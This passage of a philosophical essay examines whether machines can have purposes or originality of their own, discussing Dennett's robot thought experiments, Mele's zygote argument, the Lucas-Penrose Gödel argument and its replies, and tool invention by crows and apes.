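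Daniel Dennett, who rejected this distinction, illustrated it with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. If someone moves the machine to Panama, it will also accept quarter-balboas, because American mints used to strike them from the same stock as quarters. The internal state that used to count as detecting a quarter now counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and accepting a quarter is now a mistake. This is because the machine's owners want it to do something different, although nothing inside it has changed. Searle's supporters accept this about drinks machines but deny that the meaning of a person's thoughts depends on how anyone uses her.

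Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by sleeping in a capsule for some four hundred years. The capsule needs power and protection, and your descendants may not look after it, so you build a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots that guard other sleepers. You can't advise it while you are asleep, so you design it to make its own plans. Some of its projects may take a century, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon its mission.

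On Searle's view, the robot's only purposes are those it gets from its owner. Dennett replies that the same is true of us, because natural selection built us as what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls survival machines for our genes. If the robot's goals are really its owner's because it exists to protect the owner, then our goals should really be our genes'. And if people can have purposes of their own despite this history, as they seem to when they use contraception, perhaps the robot can too.

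Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled his astonishment that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion, even though the biology behind it was not controversial. But the biology doesn't settle the matter, because the person who builds the robot has purposes and natural selection, as Dennett himself insisted, has none. A defender of Searle can therefore say that our purposes can't come from natural selection.

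This reply identifies a difference between people and the robot, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard assembled a robot identical to yours. It would behave exactly as yours does. If your robot lacks purposes of its own because it had a designer, the accidental robot might have them, although the two are the same inside. It seems more likely that both have purposes of their own or neither does. Searle's own view doesn't depend on people lacking a designer, since he thought that original intentionality comes from the causal powers of the brain. That leaves open which powers those are and whether a machine could have them.

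The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between the two. He told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when first made, but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings. This seems to give a trained system a better claim to meanings of its own than a hand-written program has. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, so nobody can say when a state stops acquiring its meaning and starts being right or wrong. This is less of a problem for many language models, because their developers stop training them on a particular day. But Dretske could still object that the developers chose what the training rewarded.

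### A life planned before birth

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case in which a person does have a designer. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of things at one time fix everything that happens later. She knows both, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. So she creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes Mele's description of Ernie, who is mentally healthy, deliberates well and has ideal self-control, and has had no attitudes forced on him.

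In Mele's argument, the way Diana produced Ernie's zygote keeps him from being free or morally responsible for anything. But his zygote doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe, so determinism rules out freedom and responsibility for everyone. *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) reports that Mele later weakened the conclusion, dropping the claim that determinism is what takes freedom away.

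Suppose instead that the event Diana wants is that Ernie writes a certain poem. If she worked out every word beforehand, she seems to be the author and Ernie only her instrument. But suppose she made exactly the same zygote because she wanted there to be a poet, and had no idea what he would write. She would then deserve some credit, as a mother does who reads to her child, but the poem would be Ernie's. Since the zygote is the same in both cases, being designed can't by itself make Ernie an instrument. If anything does, it is that someone else had already composed the poem.

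Engineers are much more like the Diana who doesn't know what Ernie will write. AlphaGo's engineers could not have worked out move 37, and nobody had to know a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture to build the model that found one. So even if Ernie is only Diana's tool when she knows the poem he will write, we don't yet have a reason to think the same of these machines.

Even then, he may not be a pen, because he still weighs each word and rejects others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes a case by the philosopher Derk Pereboom in which someone controls a person's every decision by stimulating her brain electronically. Diana, in Mele's argument, doesn't control decisions this way after she creates the zygote. In *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, Cova finds that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases don't support Mele's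 argument.

If Ernie is unfree only because earlier events determined his actions, Diana's plan is irrelevant, and he would be just as unfree if chance had produced the zygote. If he is unfree because somebody planned his life, most people are not in his position. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) criticises four interpretations of the argument and concludes that it does not threaten compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if determinism is true.

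Someone might still think authorship depends on having the right kind of past. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) defends a similar condition for responsibility, that a person must have a certain sort of history and not merely lack a bad one. A machine might fail such a condition, but the condition would have to be about something like growing up, which Ernie did in the ordinary way, and not about whether anyone had designed him.

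### Gödel's theorem step by step

Some writers look for the difference between people and machines in what people can know. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that for any machine, people can recognise a mathematical truth that it can't prove. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving other statements from them, all exact enough for a computer to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about numbers.

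He began by giving every formula and every proof a code number. If "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, for instance, "0 = 0" could become 121. A claim about proofs, such as "this formula has no proof", then turns into a claim about numbers, which the system can express. Gödel used this to construct a statement, G, that amounts to:

G: This system cannot prove G.

Suppose the system proved G. It could then check that proof, and so also prove that a proof of G exists. But that is the denial of G, so the system would have proved both G and its denial and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

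Lucas applied this to a computer that produces truths of arithmetic. It has a limited number of parts and follows definite rules, so we can write down its assumptions and operations as a formal system. If the system is consistent, the computer will never produce that system's G, though we can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, or add a routine that keeps producing such statements, but either change would give them a different machine with a new G. Lucas wrote that the mind, being "alive", "can always go one better than any formal, ossified, dead, system can." But his argument does not depend on metabolism, and it does not imply that bacteria have any advantage over computers.

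The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and offered a new version in 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises the new version roughly as follows. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths, so F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is also sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But I worked this out using only F and the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too, and Gödel showed that it can't. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures my reasoning.

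### Whether anyone knows she is consistent

The standard reply to Lucas is that we can't see that G is true unless we know that the system is consistent. Any statement at all follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including G, and its G is false. Gödel's reasoning therefore establishes only this:

If the system is consistent, then G is true.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* quotes him as adding that he can't prove G itself unless he can prove that the machine is consistent, which is unlikely if the machine is very complicated. Much of this reasoning is now routine for computers. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) presents versions of Gödel's theorems in a form a computer can check.

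The conditional also leads to Gödel's second theorem. If a consistent system of this kind could prove its own consistency, it could combine that proof with the conditional to prove G, which it can't do. So it can't prove its own consistency. If a mathematician is such a system, she can't prove her own consistency either, and she can't use Lucas's argument to show that she isn't one.

Lucas replied that people know they are consistent apart from their mistakes. He argued that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction try to get rid of it. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but we could have to assume it and still be wrong. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published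 a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, and nobody showed the proof was wrong until 1890.

Penrose answered that such mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that only what they regard as "unassailably" true counts. This answer helps his argument only if mathematicians never regard a falsehood as unassailable, and it is hard to see how they could be sure of that.

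People also have limits like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. No one would conclude that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Paul Benacerraf added that a person might be a machine so complicated that she could never write down her own G.

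Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas believed that Gödel favoured the first possibility, but the theorem doesn't establish it. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) also holds that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that minds are not machines.

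Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, goes further and disputes the usual understanding of the second theorem. He accepts that ordinary arithmetic can't prove the single formula that logicians use to express its consistency. But he argues that this formula is stronger than consistency requires, which is only that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. He describes a procedure that takes any derivation and constructs a proof, within arithmetic, that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. Arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works.

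Artemov thinks this undercuts Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can then verify its own consistency. His interpretation departs from the standard one, and he concedes that a trick procedure could meet the same formal requirement, so somebody has to judge whether the proof is genuine. Even under his interpretation, arithmetic can't prove its G, which Lucas could still point to. Putnam's reply is simpler and doesn't require reinterpreting the theorem.

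### Machines that make mistakes

Lucas's argument also assumes that the machine never contradicts itself. Turing had already questioned this assumption in a 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). A machine that makes guesses can assert its own G, though it will probably assert some falsehoods too. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to make mistakes at times and to say new and interesting things at others, much as people do.

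Lucas believed that a fallible machine that corrected its mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. But to apply the theorem to such a machine, we would need a system that produces exactly the conclusions the machine never withdraws. We have no general way to identify those conclusions, because the machine might still withdraw one it has held for years.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would show very little about originality. The procedure for constructing G is the same for every system, so a person who follows it isn't being original. But the machine's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture was new, and the model wrote it inside a formal system.

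Lucas also conceded, though people rarely mention it, that a sufficiently complicated artefact might start doing intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. He would then say that its builders had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. So he did not apply the design-limit claim to everything engineers could ever build. But present systems don't meet his condition, since anyone with enough time could calculate what a trained network will do from its weights and inputs.

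*Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) describes Sheri Markose's hypothesis, based on Gödel's ideas, that self-reference explains how living things produce novelty. Lucas used those ideas in nearly the opposite way, to argue that asking a machine about itself exposes what it can't do. In Markose's account, the immune system keeps a representation of the body's own genetic code and uses something like a Gödel sentence to detect when a virus has interfered with it. The virus and its host then have to keep surprising each other in an endless arms race. She believes that the human brain has a similar ability.

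The editorial calls this a bold hypothesis and reports no experiment that tests it. Markose also thinks that self-improving programs called Gödel machines miss the key idea. But if novelty in living things does come from codes that refer to themselves, that would be a reason to think a suitable program could produce it too.

### Crows, apes and children

People are also alive, and computers are not. But life can't be all that makes people original, because moss and jellyfish are alive and produce nothing that most of us would call creative. A composer must have something that a jellyfish lacks, and we can ask whether a machine could have it too.

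Cleverer animals help to show what it might be. New Caledonian crows use twigs to get insects out of wood. In 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported giving two captive crows, Betty and Abel, a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When Abel took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. In later trials with only straight wire, she did this nine times out of ten.

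Although Betty seemed to invent this on the spot, she may have been applying an old habit to a new material. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs when they make tools. A 2018 experiment by Auguste von Bayern and colleagues is harder to explain as habit. They gave eight crows pieces that were too short to reach some food but could be fitted together. Four crows joined the pieces into a longer tool without having learned to do so, and one made tools from three or more pieces.

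Apes can be inventive too. In 2007, Natacha Mendes, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call showed five orangutans a peanut floating out of reach in a tube. All five fetched water in their mouths and spat it into the tube until the peanut rose. Young children, by contrast, are surprisingly bad at Betty's task. When Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a pipe cleaner and a bucket in a tube, most of the youngest did not think to make a hook. Those children will still grow up to invent far more than any crow, so their failure does not show that crows are more creative than people.

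Much of what people invent depends on other people. A person who grew up alone on an island would probably invent a few tools but no symphonies. Language and teaching let each generation start from what earlier ones discovered, so a modest difference in individual inventiveness could grow into an enormous difference in what a species produces. This suggests that people differ from crows largely in degree.

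Someone who thinks people differ from other animals in kind can point out that people also invent stories, games and new aims for themselves. Experiments that reward animals with food can't show whether a crow would do anything similar. But if people do differ in kind, being alive can't explain the difference, because crows are alive too. If language and a shared culture explain it, then language models have learned from a great deal of both, though they have never handled physical objects.

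None of this shows that life is unnecessary, because crows, apes and children are all alive. But anyone who claims that a thing must be alive to exceed its programming needs a separate reason to think that originality requires life, such as the argument from needs.
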